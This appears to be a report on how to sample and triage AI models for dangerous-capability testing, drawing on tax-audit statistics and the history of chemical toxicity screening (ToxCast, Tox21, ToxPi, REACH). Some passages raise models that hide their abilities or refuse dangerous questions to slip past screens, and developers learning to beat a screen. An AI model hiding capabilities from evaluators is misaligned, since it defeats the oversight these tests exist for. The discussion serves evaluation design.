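| All in the strong family | 300, 0, 0 | 4.5 | About 99% | No estimate for the other groups |

Testing only the strong family is clearly the best way to find dangerous models, but it provides no evidence about the other 19,000. Neyman's formula is the best of the three methods for estimating how many models are dangerous, but its typical error is still larger than the number itself. When dangerous models are this rare, 300 tests can give an upper bound on their number but not an accurate estimate.

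Neyman's formula also requires evaluators to guess each family's danger rate before they test it. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as they test a random sample of models from every family and weight the results by family size.

In a size-weighted sample, a model's chance of selection is proportional to a measure of its size, such as downloads. This works well for estimating what share of downloads goes to dangerous models, but badly for finding obscure dangerous models. A sample will almost certainly miss a dangerous model that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. If the sample does include it, the formula that corrects for unequal chances of selection will count it as 5,000 dangerous models.

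A sample weighted by downloads would keep returning to the same few official releases, because downloads are so concentrated. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads. That would be only about 30 models, whereas in the site's own logs it took 2,875 models to reach about half of all downloads. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both show that usage is very uneven.

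Popularity is also a poor guide to ability. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 derivatives of four open base models and found "hidden gems", unpopular models that beat every popular one in the same family, in all four families. One rarely downloaded derivative of Llama-3.1-8B solved 96.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. The best models didn't cluster near the base model in the family tree, and over 90% of the gems had no documentation of the skill they were good at.

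Some of these gains are probably luck, because the top score among several hundred models will overstate that model's ability when each test has only about 500 questions. Luck could explain a gain of one or two points, but not a gain of almost 13. The study covered ordinary skills such as mathematics and programming, but a derivative trained for hacking could easily be just as obscure.

### The chance of finding nothing

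If a share *p* of models is dangerous, one random test has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a harmless model. The probability that *n* independent tests all do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one dangerous model is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the invented case, *p* is 20 in 20,000, or 0.001. With 300 tests, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. At 40 full evaluations a year, those tests would take seven and a half years and would most likely find nothing. For a 95% chance, the formula gives about 3,000 tests, or 75 years' work. (The true figure is nearer 2,800, because nobody would test the same model twice.)

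If a full evaluation catches only 80% of dangerous models, evaluators should replace *p* with 0.8*p*, which lowers the chance of finding at least one in 300 tests to 21%.

Even if all *n* results are harmless, evaluators can estimate an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of *n* harmless results, equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, if they had more than 30 patients.

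After 300 harmless results, the upper limit on the share of dangerous models is 3/300, or 1%. In a population of 20,000, that allows up to about 200 dangerous models, ten times the true number. *Single event*, a statistics page from the University of York, describes a stricter version that uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 1.2%, or nearly 250 models.

Evaluators can go wrong by treating the upper limit as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits in later decisions to be cautious can backfire. For example, a team that planned for 200 dangerous models might divert tests from models it already suspects to search for others that mostly don't exist.

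The paper's alternative is to combine the results with earlier knowledge. Suppose the evaluators' information before sampling was worth about as much as having tested 1,000 models and found one dangerous. After 300 harmless results, their best estimate would be that one model in 1,300 is dangerous, or about 15 models in total, with an upper limit of about 46. Most of that precision comes from the starting assumption, so they should publish the assumption and show how the answer changes without it.

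### Letting early results guide later tests

Adaptive sampling uses the results of early tests to choose later ones. Much of the research with similar names solves a different problem. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) and *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), the set of candidate models is fixed, and an algorithm chooses which examples people should label to identify the best model. This saves labelling work, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has too many models to test.

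Kahana and colleagues adapted sequential halving to choose among models. This method tests every model on a few questions, drops the worst half, tests the rest on more questions, and repeats until one remains. Most uploads were poor or broken, so the researchers cut each family to 100 models after the first round. They also gave all the remaining models the same questions so that none benefited from an easier set.

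With an average budget of 50 questions per model, the first round used 30 questions and the last used 600. In families of 280 to 650 tested models, the model the method chose had an average true rank between 1.6 and 3.6. Dividing the questions equally among all the models gave average ranks between 17 and 115.

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm choose both the task and the two agents to compare in each round. They tested this on artificial data and on agents that play Atari games. Elo, the rating system used in chess, reliably reduced ranking errors, but a newer method did considerably better on the Atari data.

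Both approaches could help evaluators run a cheap screen on more models for the same money, but neither is a method for choosing which models get a four-week evaluation. Kahana and colleagues looked for the single best model, while triage has to find every model above a danger threshold. Their method also permanently drops models that do badly on a few questions, so a model that refuses dangerous questions or hides its ability would be dropped in the first round.

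Adaptive choice is most useful when related models tend to share the same danger. In an example adapted from Garnett and colleagues, a team has two tests left. Two sibling models have a 10% chance of both being dangerous and are otherwise both harmless. A third, unrelated model has a 12% chance of being dangerous. A team that always tests the model most likely to be dangerous starts with the unrelated model, then tests one sibling, and finds 0.22 dangerous models on average. If it starts with a sibling, it can test the other sibling after a dangerous result and the unrelated model after a harmless one, which raises the average to 0.31.

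The same reasoning can lead evaluators to abandon a family too early. In the strong family from the earlier example, 1.5% of models are dangerous. If evaluators abandoned a family after five harmless results, they would abandon this one 93% of the time, although it contains three-quarters of all the dangerous models. Because they would have stopped testing there, no later result would correct the mistake. Garnett and colleagues note that a program can search or survey very well and still be completely wrong about large regions it has not explored.

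In the IRS study, always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found the most money, so exploration may sometimes be unnecessary. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the population was varied enough, and the predictions noisy enough, for this method to explore by accident. They caution that this might not happen in a larger population. For AI models, it is safer to run a minimum number of random tests in every model family, whatever the early results.

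### Random checks on models that passed a screen

Evaluators who fully test only the models that a screen flags will find its false alarms but not its misses. The only direct way to measure the misses is to fully evaluate a random sample of the models that the screen passed. Evaluators can also run the screen on models they have deliberately made dangerous. This is quicker, but it covers only the kinds of danger they already know how to create.

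One objection to random checks is that they use scarce expert time on models that are almost certainly harmless. In the invented case, the screen passed 18,983 models, of which two were dangerous. Random checks of this group would find a dangerous model about once in 9,500 tests, compared with once in 57 for the flagged group. For every ten tests moved to random checks, the team would therefore find about 0.18 fewer dangerous models in the flagged group. Even 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding either of the two missed models. If they found neither, the upper limit on missed models would still be about 190, so the screen's true sensitivity could be as low as 9%.

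This objection is right about small error rates. A few dozen checks can't show that a screen is good, but they can reveal that it has failed badly. Suppose developers had learned to beat the screen, and 5% of the models that passed in the strong family were dangerous. Forty random checks of those models would have an 87% chance of finding at least one dangerous model. Evaluators should therefore concentrate random checks where a failure would matter most, such as in capable families and among models that refused many questions, and keep a few for the rest of the list. The number of checks depends on the whole testing budget.

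Tax authorities accept this drawback, partly because random audits improve their targeting. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023), a chapter of its staff manual, says that audits with no adjustments are "just as important" as those with large ones. The IRS updates the formula that selects suspicious returns by comparing inaccurate returns with accurate ones. The manual acknowledges the burden on honest taxpayers and tells examiners to settle what they can from existing records before contacting anyone. AI evaluators could similarly start with earlier results for the parent model and fully evaluate only what remains uncertain.

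Targeted checks alone can miss a growing problem, as British tax figures show. According to *Tax gaps* (2026), an annual estimate from the UK tax authority, HMRC, random enquiries found that 55% of small businesses had under-declared their corporation tax in 2022–23, up from 20% in 2018–19. Yet enforcement revenue stayed at about £0.1 billion a year between 2020–21 and 2022–23, while the estimated gap before enforcement rose from £9.3 billion to £14.8 billion.

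Part of the increase comes from better auditing and record-keeping, which HMRC can't separate from a real change in behaviour. AI evaluators will have the same difficulty, because better elicitation will make models look more dangerous from one year to the next. They could retest a few old models with each new method to see how much of the change comes from the method.

TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* criticises HMRC for basing its corporation tax estimate on random audits of only 337 businesses out of about 5.1 million. Precision depends mainly on the number of audits rather than the fraction of businesses audited. If the 337 businesses were a simple random sample, the margin of error on a rate of 55% would be about five percentage points. TaxWatch is right, though, that the sample is too small to break down by cause. If one AI model in 1,000 had dangerous capabilities, a random sample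 of 337 models would probably include none of them.

Food inspectors also combine random and targeted tests. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2026) reported how many food samples broke the rules on pesticide residues in 2024.

| Programme | Samples | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU-coordinated | 9,842 | 1.2% |
| National | 86,449 | 1.8% |
| Increased import controls | 39,433 | 3.6% |

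The EU-coordinated programme takes random samples of commonly eaten foods, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Report* (2025). EFSA's *Pesticide residues in food* explains that national authorities take account of risk factors such as past violations. The import controls focus on particular hazards, products and countries. Inspectors were three times as likely to find a violation in the import checks as in the random samples. The programmes cover different foods, so this isn't a clean measure of how well targeting works, but using the import results to estimate the risk in ordinary food would probably give a rate that was much too high.

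### Models missing from the list

These calculations assume a complete *sampling frame*, the list from which evaluators draw the sample. A larger sample won't find dangerous models that are missing from the list. Suppose evaluators correctly estimated from a sample that 20 of 20,000 public models were dangerous, but companies also held 2,000 private models, 2% of them dangerous. The private models would include 40 dangerous ones, twice as many as the public list.

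Filters can remove many models from a sampling frame before testing starts. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved records for 834,963 models on Hugging Face and looked for adapters by requiring a particular tag and configuration file, which left 49,982. Another count found 225,716 adapters among the derivatives of just 20 organisations' models. The counts may cover different dates, and adapters for image models often carry other tags, but a frame that depends on one tag could clearly miss many adapters.

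*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) shows how much a selection process can narrow the evidence. The researchers wanted to test a patch that restores a model's lost safeguards. They began with four popular base models of one to two billion weights and used tags to find 2,688 public derivatives. A keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety kept 1,298. An AI model then checked whether each description covered the task, training method, data and safety, and only 65 covered all four. The researchers finally chose a varied set by hand, and their main study used 14 models from two of the base families, including the originals.

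Han and Takahashi say that their selection favours well-documented models and isn't a uniform random sample. That is reasonable for testing a patch on many kinds of model, and they deliberately included some whose makers had removed the safeguards. But nobody can use the averages to estimate how common unsafe fine-tunes are. Weighting can't fix this, because the hand-picked models had no known probability of selection.

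The averages are also sensitive to the inclusion of a single model. Eight Llama models scored, on average, 4.9 points lower on safety and 4.8 points lower on resisting cyber misuse than Meta's safety-trained version. One of the eight was Meta's base model from before that training. Without it, the average gaps fall to 3.1 and 0.6 points.

One derivative was trained on a content-safety dataset and had a safety note in its description, but it scored 14.2 points lower on safety than Meta's version. Han and Takahashi call such notes "a poor prior" for deciding which models need attention. For estimating prevalence, it would be better to sample at random from all 2,688 derivatives, including the undocumented ones.

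Even a random sample can become biased if many of the chosen models don't run. Kahana and colleagues selected up to 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters from each family, mostly the most popular plus 100 at random. Many failed to download or start, and only 40 Mistral-7B adapters remained. A file with missing weights is probably harmless, but one that needs an old version of a software package may work for an attacker who installs it. Evaluators should try to repair a random selection of the failures and report the rest as untested, because replacing them with models that run would bias the sample.

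A list of models made on one day under-represents those that are soon taken down. A model that is public for one week has only about a one in four chance of appearing in a monthly snapshot, although people may keep sharing copies after it is removed. Daily lists would catch most of these models. Evaluators should also save the weights of each selected model immediately, since the repository may be removed before the test begins.

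No public list includes the models that companies use only internally. A regulator could require developers to keep a register of these models, including checkpoints used by staff or automated agents, and choose which ones to test. The developer shouldn't make that choice, because it could leave out the models that worry it most. Without such a register, evaluators should limit their conclusions to public models.

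Evaluators could sample in two stages, first choosing a model at random and then choosing one of its agent configurations, meaning the tools, instructions and computing budget it runs with. The second stage requires a list of configurations, which usually only the company hosting the model could provide. The company could draw random sessions from its logs and share the configurations without the users' data. Sampling by session would favour heavily used configurations, so it could miss a rare one with access to a biological design tool. The company should therefore put configurations with sensitive tools in a separate stratum. No such logs exist for open models that people run on their own computers, so evaluators have to build plausible configurations themselves.

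## How toxicologists ranked thousands of untested chemicals

In the early 1980s, toxicologists used random sampling to estimate how many chemicals still needed testing. They already knew there were too many to test them all. *The Toxicity Data Landscape for Environmental Chemicals* (Judson, Richard and colleagues, 2008) reports that companies in the United States and Canada widely use about 30,000 chemicals. Testing one thoroughly on animals costs millions of dollars and can take two to three years.

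### Measuring the backlog

The National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals for the US federal government, asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, how much testing remained to be done. For the resulting study, *Toxicity Testing* (1984), the council's committees merged official lists of pesticides, cosmetics, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals into one list of 65,725 entries. About a fifth were duplicates, which left some 53,500 substances.

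The committees drew a stratified random sample of 675 entries, then randomly chose 100 for close study from those with at least a minimum of toxicity data. For each of the 100, experts asked which tests the substance needed, which had been done and how well, and whether the results were good enough to judge the danger to health. This took thousands of hours over three years.

| Category | Substances studied | Estimated share needing more tests |
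|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 15 | 82% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 15 | 90% |
| Food additives | 15 | 95% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 15 | 98% |
| Industrial chemicals | 40 | Essentially all |

The samples were small, so these percentages are rough. None of the 40 industrial chemicals had enough data for a complete assessment, but if they were a simple random sample, the true share with enough data could still be as high as 7%. The figures for drugs may understate the available data because the committees couldn't see companies' private data. But all 100 substances had passed a minimum standard, so the ones left out probably had worse data.

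The study estimated how many substances lacked tests, but not how many were toxic. The National Academies noted that estimating the number of toxic substances would have required a sample of far more than 100. Information on exposure was also poor, and for 36 of the 100 substances, the committees found nothing showing how much reached people.

Later surveys suggest that the gap persisted. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found no public record of even basic toxicity results for nearly 75% of the chemicals that American companies produced in the largest amounts. In 2008, Judson, Richard and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined the agency's lists of pesticide ingredients, water contaminants and high-volume industrial chemicals, which gave them 9,912 distinct chemicals. Of these, 26% had been evaluated for cancer and 11% for harm to reproduction.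 Only 2,767, or 28%, appeared in at least one of the most reliable sources of toxicity data. Testing the other 7,145 at just $1 million each would have cost more than $7 billion.

The three surveys used different lists and different standards, so they don't show a trend. Because the 2008 list favoured chemicals that regulators already had a reason to care about, coverage of all chemicals in commerce was probably lower.

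### Production volume as a trigger

Regulators first sorted the backlog by data they could easily look up, most obviously production volume. The National Research Council reviewed the ranking systems in use by 1984 and found that most of the multistage ones began with a chemical's class, use or volume. Exposure came next and toxicity last, probably because assessing toxicity took the most expert time. But starting with crude criteria will eliminate some chemicals by mistake.

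Production volume is only a rough proxy for exposure. In *Detailed Description of the Operation of an Illustrative System*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1984 report, a committee estimated that a food chemical or drug made in quantities above 10,000 pounds a year had a 20% chance of high exposure. The threshold for an industrial chemical to have the same chance was 100 million pounds a year, because much less of it ends up in people. For industrial chemicals made in the smallest quantities, the estimate was 7%. The committee called some of its design figures highly speculative, but if these estimates are even roughly right, industrial chemicals made in the largest quantities are only about three times as likely to have high exposure as those made in the smallest.

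The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, uses volume to decide which substances need safety data. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply safety data. Larger tonnages require more data.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health tests added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term poisoning |
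| 10 | More tests for genetic damage, a 28-day animal study, a screening test for reproductive harm |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study, a study of development before birth |
| 1,000 | A developmental study in a second species, a full reproductive study, sometimes a cancer study |

This puts the burden of proof on the company, and an inspector can check it from sales and customs records. But apart from some exemptions, a tonne of an intermediate that never leaves a sealed reactor counts much the same as a tonne of something people spray in their kitchens. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so ten importers can each bring in 900 kilograms of a substance, nine tonnes in total, without any of them having to register it.

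### Inference from similar chemicals, and assessment by group

REACH lets companies fill some gaps without new tests, by inference from similar chemicals. Toxicologists call this *read-across*. They group chemicals with similar structures and physical properties, test some of them, and apply the results to the rest. If the chemicals in a group differ only in the length of a carbon chain, and toxicity rises steadily with length among the tested ones, then estimating the toxicity of an untested chemical is fairly safe when its chain length is within the tested range and riskier when it is outside.

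Small differences in structure can also greatly change a chemical's toxicity. The solvent hexane, which has six carbon atoms, damages nerves because the body converts it into a compound that attacks them. Pentane and heptane, which have five and seven, do little or none of this damage. Someone who had tested only pentane and heptane would have wrongly concluded that hexane was similarly harmless to nerves. A good case for read-across therefore has to cover what the body does with each chemical as well as its structure.

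Judson, Richard and colleagues found that 1,274 of their 9,912 chemicals belonged to at least one of 256 groups that American and international programmes had defined. Many of the groups were still proposals. In most groups, few members had toxicity data that could be used to infer anything about the others.

Grouping chemicals can also prevent what regulators call regrettable substitution. When a government restricts one chemical, the easiest replacement for manufacturers to find is often a close relative. The EU restricted bisphenol A, which can disrupt hormones, in till receipts from 2020. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, which differs only slightly and also acts on hormone receptors. Volume triggers can make this worse, because a substitute starts out with low sales and so needs few tests.

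If regulators assess a whole family of chemicals at once, a company gains nothing by replacing one member with another that is equally harmful. The European Chemicals Agency did this for 148 bisphenols in 2022 and concluded that more than 30 needed restricting. However, a harmless chemical may be suspected until somebody shows that it differs from the rest of its family. That seems fair when the suspected harm is serious and the chemicals act in the same way, but much less fair when they share only a name or a use.

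### Screening chemicals with cells and proteins

Volume and structure say nothing directly about what an untested chemical does to living tissue. Robert Kavlock, who ran the EPA's centre for computational toxicology, told Schmidt (2009), in *TOX 21*, that the agency wanted to put more biology into its choice of chemicals for animal testing. Its method was *high-throughput screening*, which drug companies had developed to search for new medicines. Tice, Austin and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Human Hazard Characterization of Chemicals*, describe how a federal laboratory adapted it:

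1. **Prepare the chemicals.** Staff dissolve each one in a solvent and check its identity and purity. Chemicals that evaporate easily or won't dissolve mostly have to be left out.
2. **Choose a test, or assay.** Some assays use an isolated protein, such as an enzyme. Others use living cells, which scientists may have engineered to glow when a chemical switches on a particular receptor.
3. **Apply many doses.** A robot puts tiny amounts into plates with 1,536 wells each. It typically tests every chemical at 15 concentrations, the highest more than 10,000 times the lowest.
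4. **Read the plates.** A detector measures the light from each well. Software sets the reading for wells with only solvent at 0% and the reading for a chemical known to work at 100%.
5. **Fit a curve.** Software looks for a response that rises or falls with concentration, and labels the chemical active, inactive or inconclusive.
6. **Build a profile.** The results from all the assays together form the chemical's activity profile, a list of the biological targets it affects and the concentrations at which it does so.

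The curve in the fifth step usually follows the Hill equation:

*R* = *M* / (1 + (*A*/*c*)ⁿ)

*R* is the response at concentration *c*, *M* is the maximum response, and *n* sets how steeply the curve rises. When *c* equals *A*, the response is half its maximum, and toxicologists call this concentration the AC50. A low AC50 means a small amount of the chemical is enough to have an effect.

Older screens tested each chemical at a single concentration, which led to frequent false positives and false negatives. Testing at 15 concentrations makes errors easier to spot, because one odd reading rarely looks like a smooth curve. The robots also make it practical to repeat tests. The one Schmidt visited cost $10 million and could produce up to 2.2 million data points a week. At that rate, testing 10,000 chemicals three times at each of 15 concentrations would take about a day and a half per assay.

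Before an assay goes into full use, it has to perform well on 1,280 substances with known effects. *Performance of the BG1Luc ER TA Method in a qHTS Format* lists the criteria, which include a signal more than three times the background. The laboratory made exceptions, and accepted one estrogen assay with a signal 2.5 times the background.

Some weaknesses come from the method itself. The liver turns certain harmless chemicals into toxic ones, but when Tice and colleagues wrote, the robots could not include this step because the usual liver extract killed the cells within hours. Some chemicals also give a false signal because they glow by themselves or block the enzyme that produces the light that the tests measure.

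### ToxCast and Tox21

*In Vitro Screening of Environmental Chemicals for Targeted Testing Prioritization* (Judson, Houck and colleagues, 2009) reports that the first phase of ToxCast, the EPA's screening programme, covered 309 chemicals in 467 assays. Although the programme was meant to deal with untested chemicals, most of the 309 were pesticides, whose makers had already submitted full sets of animal tests. This let the EPA compare the new results with known harms, and early comparisons found a weak link between the two.

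The assays used nine technologies and produced 624 measurements for each chemical. Only 0.5% of chemical-assay pairs showed strong activity, meaning an effect at concentrations below one micromolar, and 87 assays detected no effect at any concentration. The team grouped the assays into 33 biological pathways and found that some chemical families affected many more pathways than others. A typical pyrethroid insecticide affected about ten, while sulfonylurea weedkillers affected only a few.

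Tox21 began in 2008 as a partnership between the EPA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institutes of Health, and the Food and Drug Administration joined in 2010. It took the opposite approach, with fewer assays and many more chemicals. Its pilot phase used about 70 assays and two collections of 1,408 and 1,462 compounds, with 411 in common. For the next phase, the partners cut a list of about 120,000 compounds to about 11,000, largely by removing those the robots couldn't handle. The finished library had more than 10,000 samples of 8,193 compounds.

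In the pilot, between 0.07% and 41% of compounds were active, depending on the assay, so an "active" result means little unless you know which assay produced it. Coverage is also uneven. According to *Analysis of in vitro profiling data of cosmetic ingredients*, the library has now been tested in about 90 assays, almost half of which concern nuclear receptors, the proteins through which hormones switch genes on and off.

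Hill, Karmaus and colleagues combined and cleaned the results of both programmes in *Enhancing toxicological interpretation and reporting of in vitro high-throughput screening data* (2026). Their dataset covers 9,614 chemicals and 1,366 kinds of measurement, although not every chemical went through every assay. They flagged 580,402 response curves because of doubts about the sample, such as the wrong substance in the tube or too little of it. More than a third of these flags were precautionary, because another sample of the same chemical had failed and nobody had checked this one. They flagged another 242,516 curves for problems with the fit, and 74,012 because the chemical might have interfered with the detector. A ranking based on the raw results would have included a lot of doubtful data.

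### Combining results into a score

The Toxicological Priority Index, or ToxPi, reduces each chemical's profile of hundreds of entries to one number, so that chemicals can be ranked. Reif, Martin and colleagues developed it in *Endocrine Profiling and Prioritization of Environmental Chemicals Using ToxCast Data* (2010) to help the EPA decide which chemicals to test for effects on hormones. The first tier of those tests costs about half a million dollars per chemical. The EPA's list of candidates has about 10,200 substances, according to *Optimizing androgen receptor prioritization using high-throughput assay-based activity models*, so putting them all through the first tier would cost around $5 billion.

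ToxPi looks like a pie chart in which the slices differ in length. Reif and colleagues used ten slices. Five covered groups of assays, such as those for estrogen or androgen receptors, and the others covered biological pathways and how easily the body absorbs the chemical. They divided each chemical's result on a slice by the highest result of any chemical, to get a value between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum:

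*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the value for slice *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and in this case each was 0.1.

Suppose one chemical is the strongest on the estrogen slice, which has a weight of 0.1, and has no effect on the other slices. Its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A second chemical that reaches 0.3 on every slice scores 0.3 and ranks much higher, even though the first may be the one that harms a fetus. If the estrogen slice had half the total weight, the first would score 0.5 and rank above the second. Choosing the weights requires a judgment about which harms matter, and assays can't measure that. ToxPi's main advantage is that its chart shows the slices, so a reviewer can see why a chemical got its score and object.

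A chemical's score also depends on which other chemicals are being ranked. Adding one that is twice as potent as the previous leader on one slice halves every other chemical's value on that slice, which may reorder some of them in the overall ranking.

The EPA had chosen its first 67 chemicals for hormone testing on estimated exposure alone. Those that had also been tested in ToxCast were spread across the whole ToxPi ranking. Exposure was a reasonable basis for choosing, but it meant that some of the first half-million-dollar tests went to chemicals with little sign of hormonal activity.

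### Thresholds of toxicological concern

Toxicologists can assess whether people take in too little of an untested chemical for harm to be likely. A *threshold of toxicological concern* is a daily intake below which a chemical of a given structural type probably does no harm. To set most of these thresholds, researchers collected animal studies of many chemicals of the same type and noted the highest dose of each that had no harmful effect. They took the 5th percentile of these doses and divided it by 100 as a safety margin. For chemicals that may damage DNA, they instead estimated the dose that would cause one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime.

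Luijten, Sprong and colleagues (2022) used five thresholds in *Prioritization of chemicals in food for risk assessment by integrating exposure estimates*. The last column converts them for a 70-kilogram adult.

| What the structure suggests | Threshold, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day | For a 70 kg adult, in micrograms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Possible damage to DNA | 0.0025 | 0.175 |
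| Organophosphate or carbamate, which can affect nerves | 0.3 | 21 |
| High toxicity | 1.5 | 105 |
| Intermediate toxicity | 9 | 630 |
| Low toxicity | 30 | 2,100 |

Software assigns the class from the chemical structure, so the method is quick. But the highest threshold is 12,000 times the lowest, so an error in the class can easily change the outcome. The method also doesn't work for metals, mixtures or substances that build up in the body. Critics say the studies used to set the thresholds didn't properly cover hormone disruption, immune effects or allergies.

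### The ratio of activity to exposure

When screening results are available, toxicologists can compare them with exposure directly. They first have to turn a concentration in a well into a dose for a person. Laboratories measure how fast human liver cells break the chemical down and how much of it binds to proteins in the blood. From this, a model estimates the steady concentration in the blood of someone who takes in one milligram per kilogram of body weight every day. If blood levels rise in proportion to the dose, then

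*D* = *A* / *B*

*A* is the lowest concentration that was active in the assays, *B* is the blood concentration produced by a dose of one milligram per kilogram a day, and *D* is the daily dose that would bring the blood concentration to *A*. The activity-to-exposure ratio is *D* divided by the estimated exposure, and chemicals with lower ratios get higher priority. The following numbers are invented.

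| | Chemical A | Chemical B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest active concentration (micromolar) | 3 | 30 |
| Blood concentration at 1 mg/kg a day (micromolar) | 1.5 | 60 |
| Equivalent dose (mg/kg a day) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated exposure (mg/kg a day) | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Activity-to-exposure ratio | 5,000 | 10 |

Chemical B is more urgent to test than chemical A, even though A is ten times as potent in the laboratory. The body clears B slowly, so it builds up in the blood, and people take in far more of it than of A.

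The ratios are less precise than they look. Suppose some people clear both chemicals so slowly that their blood levels are three times as high, and the exposure estimates are ten times too low. Both ratios then fall by a factor of 30, to 167 for A and 0.33 for B. A ratio below 1 means that some people may already have an active concentration in their blood. A and B are so far apart that A's ratio would still be higher even if only A's fell, but ratios of 50 and 100 are effectively tied.

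Using the lowest active concentration can also make a chemical look more dangerous just because people have studied it more. A chemical tested in 1,000 assays has had more chances to show activity at a low concentration, by accident or otherwise, than one tested in 100.

Exposure estimates are often the weaker part of a risk calculation. Sheldon and Cohen Hubal (2009) noted in *Exposure as Part of a Systems Approach for Assessing Risk* that a prediction of risk is only as good as its least understood component, and they argued that tools for estimating exposure had to become as fast as the new toxicity assays.

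### One complete funnel: chemicals in food

Luijten and colleagues, at the Dutch public health institute, used several of these methods in sequence to find which chemicals in food most needed further study.

| Stage | Entries left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Substances that European food monitoring can report | Over 2,700 | |
| Measured concentrations in the project's database | 1,057 | Not assessed |
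| Chemical structure readily available | 521 | Not assessed |
| Threshold of toxicological concern applies | 393 | 128 went straight onto the priority list |
| Estimated exposure above the threshold | 106 | 287 had low priority |
| Highest ratios of exposure to threshold, checked against screening results | 14 | 92 not checked |

To estimate exposure, the team combined food measurements from eight European countries with a survey of what 3,819 Dutch people had eaten on two days. When a laboratory tested for a chemical and didn't find it, the team assumed the food contained the smallest amount the laboratory could have detected. This is cautious, but it can raise concern about a chemical that is absent. Suppose the smallest amount of a pesticide a laboratory can detect is ten micrograms per kilogram of food, and it finds none in a food that a 70-kilogram adult eats 100 grams of a day. The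 assumed intake is 0.014 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, almost six times the threshold for chemicals that may damage DNA.

Of the 106 substances above their thresholds, 95 had been given the lowest threshold because software flagged their structure as possibly damaging to DNA. Most were pesticides that the EU had approved, so Luijten and colleagues thought that few of them really damaged DNA. They recalculated for 87 such substances (the paper's counts differ slightly) and found that only 19 would exceed the next threshold up. A few standard laboratory tests for mutations could therefore take more than three-quarters of the 87 off the list, and companies probably have many of the results on file already.

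The screening ruled out fewer substances than the table suggests. The priority list contained 234 of the 521 substances assessed, or 45%, made up of 106 above their thresholds and 128, such as metals, to which no threshold applied. More substances dropped out for lack of data than for low risk. The team dropped 536 entries at the third stage because it hadn't matched them with a chemical structure, and it stressed that nobody should regard these as safe.

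Finally, the team checked the 14 substances against published screening results, including some from ToxCast, and found results for ten. Seven of the ten showed at least one strong sign of toxicity, including acrylamide, which forms in fried and baked food. An eighth showed a moderate sign. The other two had weak results, but these are not very informative because the substances had been through few of the assays. The team also looked up seven substances that people consume in relatively large amounts from the part of the list without thresholds, and found no screening results for any of them. If the team had started from the screening data, it could not have ranked these seven or the four of the 14 that had no results.

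## How well chemical screening predicted harm, and what carries over to AI

The Dutch researchers treated strong activity in the screening assays as a reason for concern. That makes sense only if activity in a dish of cells is related to harm in a living body. Toxicologists have checked this by screening chemicals already tested on animals. The screens predicted animal results poorly in general, but they detected one kind of hormone effect well and worked fairly well for setting a dose below which harm is unlikely.

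### Predicting animal results

The EPA originally hoped that combinations of ToxCast assays would predict the results of animal studies. *Incorporating New Technologies into Toxicity Testing and Risk Assessment* (Thomas, 2012) tested this idea on 309 chemicals, using about 500 assays and 60 different results from animal studies, such as liver tumours in rats. For each result, Thomas's team split the chemicals into five groups, fitted a model to four and used it to predict the fifth. The team tried 84 combinations of statistical methods, so an unlucky choice of method can't explain the outcome. It then repeated the exercise with descriptions of each chemical's structure instead of the assay results.

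The assays predicted harm no better than chemical structure did, and combining the two made almost no difference. Converting the assay concentrations into doses didn't help either. This is a serious problem for using the assays for triage, because software can describe a chemical's structure in moments, without a robot or a sample.

Earlier studies had reported accuracies of 71% to 80% for some kinds of harm. In two of them, the researchers had first selected promising assays, and Thomas found that this biased the results. If researchers choose assays because they match the animal results for all 309 chemicals, the chemicals they later set aside for testing have already influenced the model.

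A few single assays did very well, though. One tested whether chemicals bound to rat acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need. The odds of blocking that enzyme in live rats were 87 times as high for chemicals that bound to it as for other chemicals. The assay and the animal study measured almost the same thing.

Animal results may also be the wrong standard. *Modelling the Tox21 10 K chemical profiles for in vivo toxicity prediction* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2016) built models from tests of about 10,000 chemicals and found that the models predicted toxicity in humans better than toxicity in animals. Many assays use human cells or proteins, so some of the errors Thomas counted could reflect differences between rats and people.

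### One pathway and 18 assays

*Integrated Model of Chemical Perturbations of a Biological Pathway* (Judson, Magpantay and colleagues, 2015) had the narrower aim of determining whether a chemical acts on the estrogen receptor. It combined 18 assays that follow such an effect step by step. The chemical binds to the receptor, two receptors pair up, the pair attaches to DNA, the cell makes RNA and then protein, and the cells multiply. A chemical that acts on the receptor should affect assays at most of these steps, while one that merely glows should affect only the assays that measure light.

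The model treats each assay's response as a sum of possible causes:

*Aᵢ* = Σ *FᵢⱼRⱼ*

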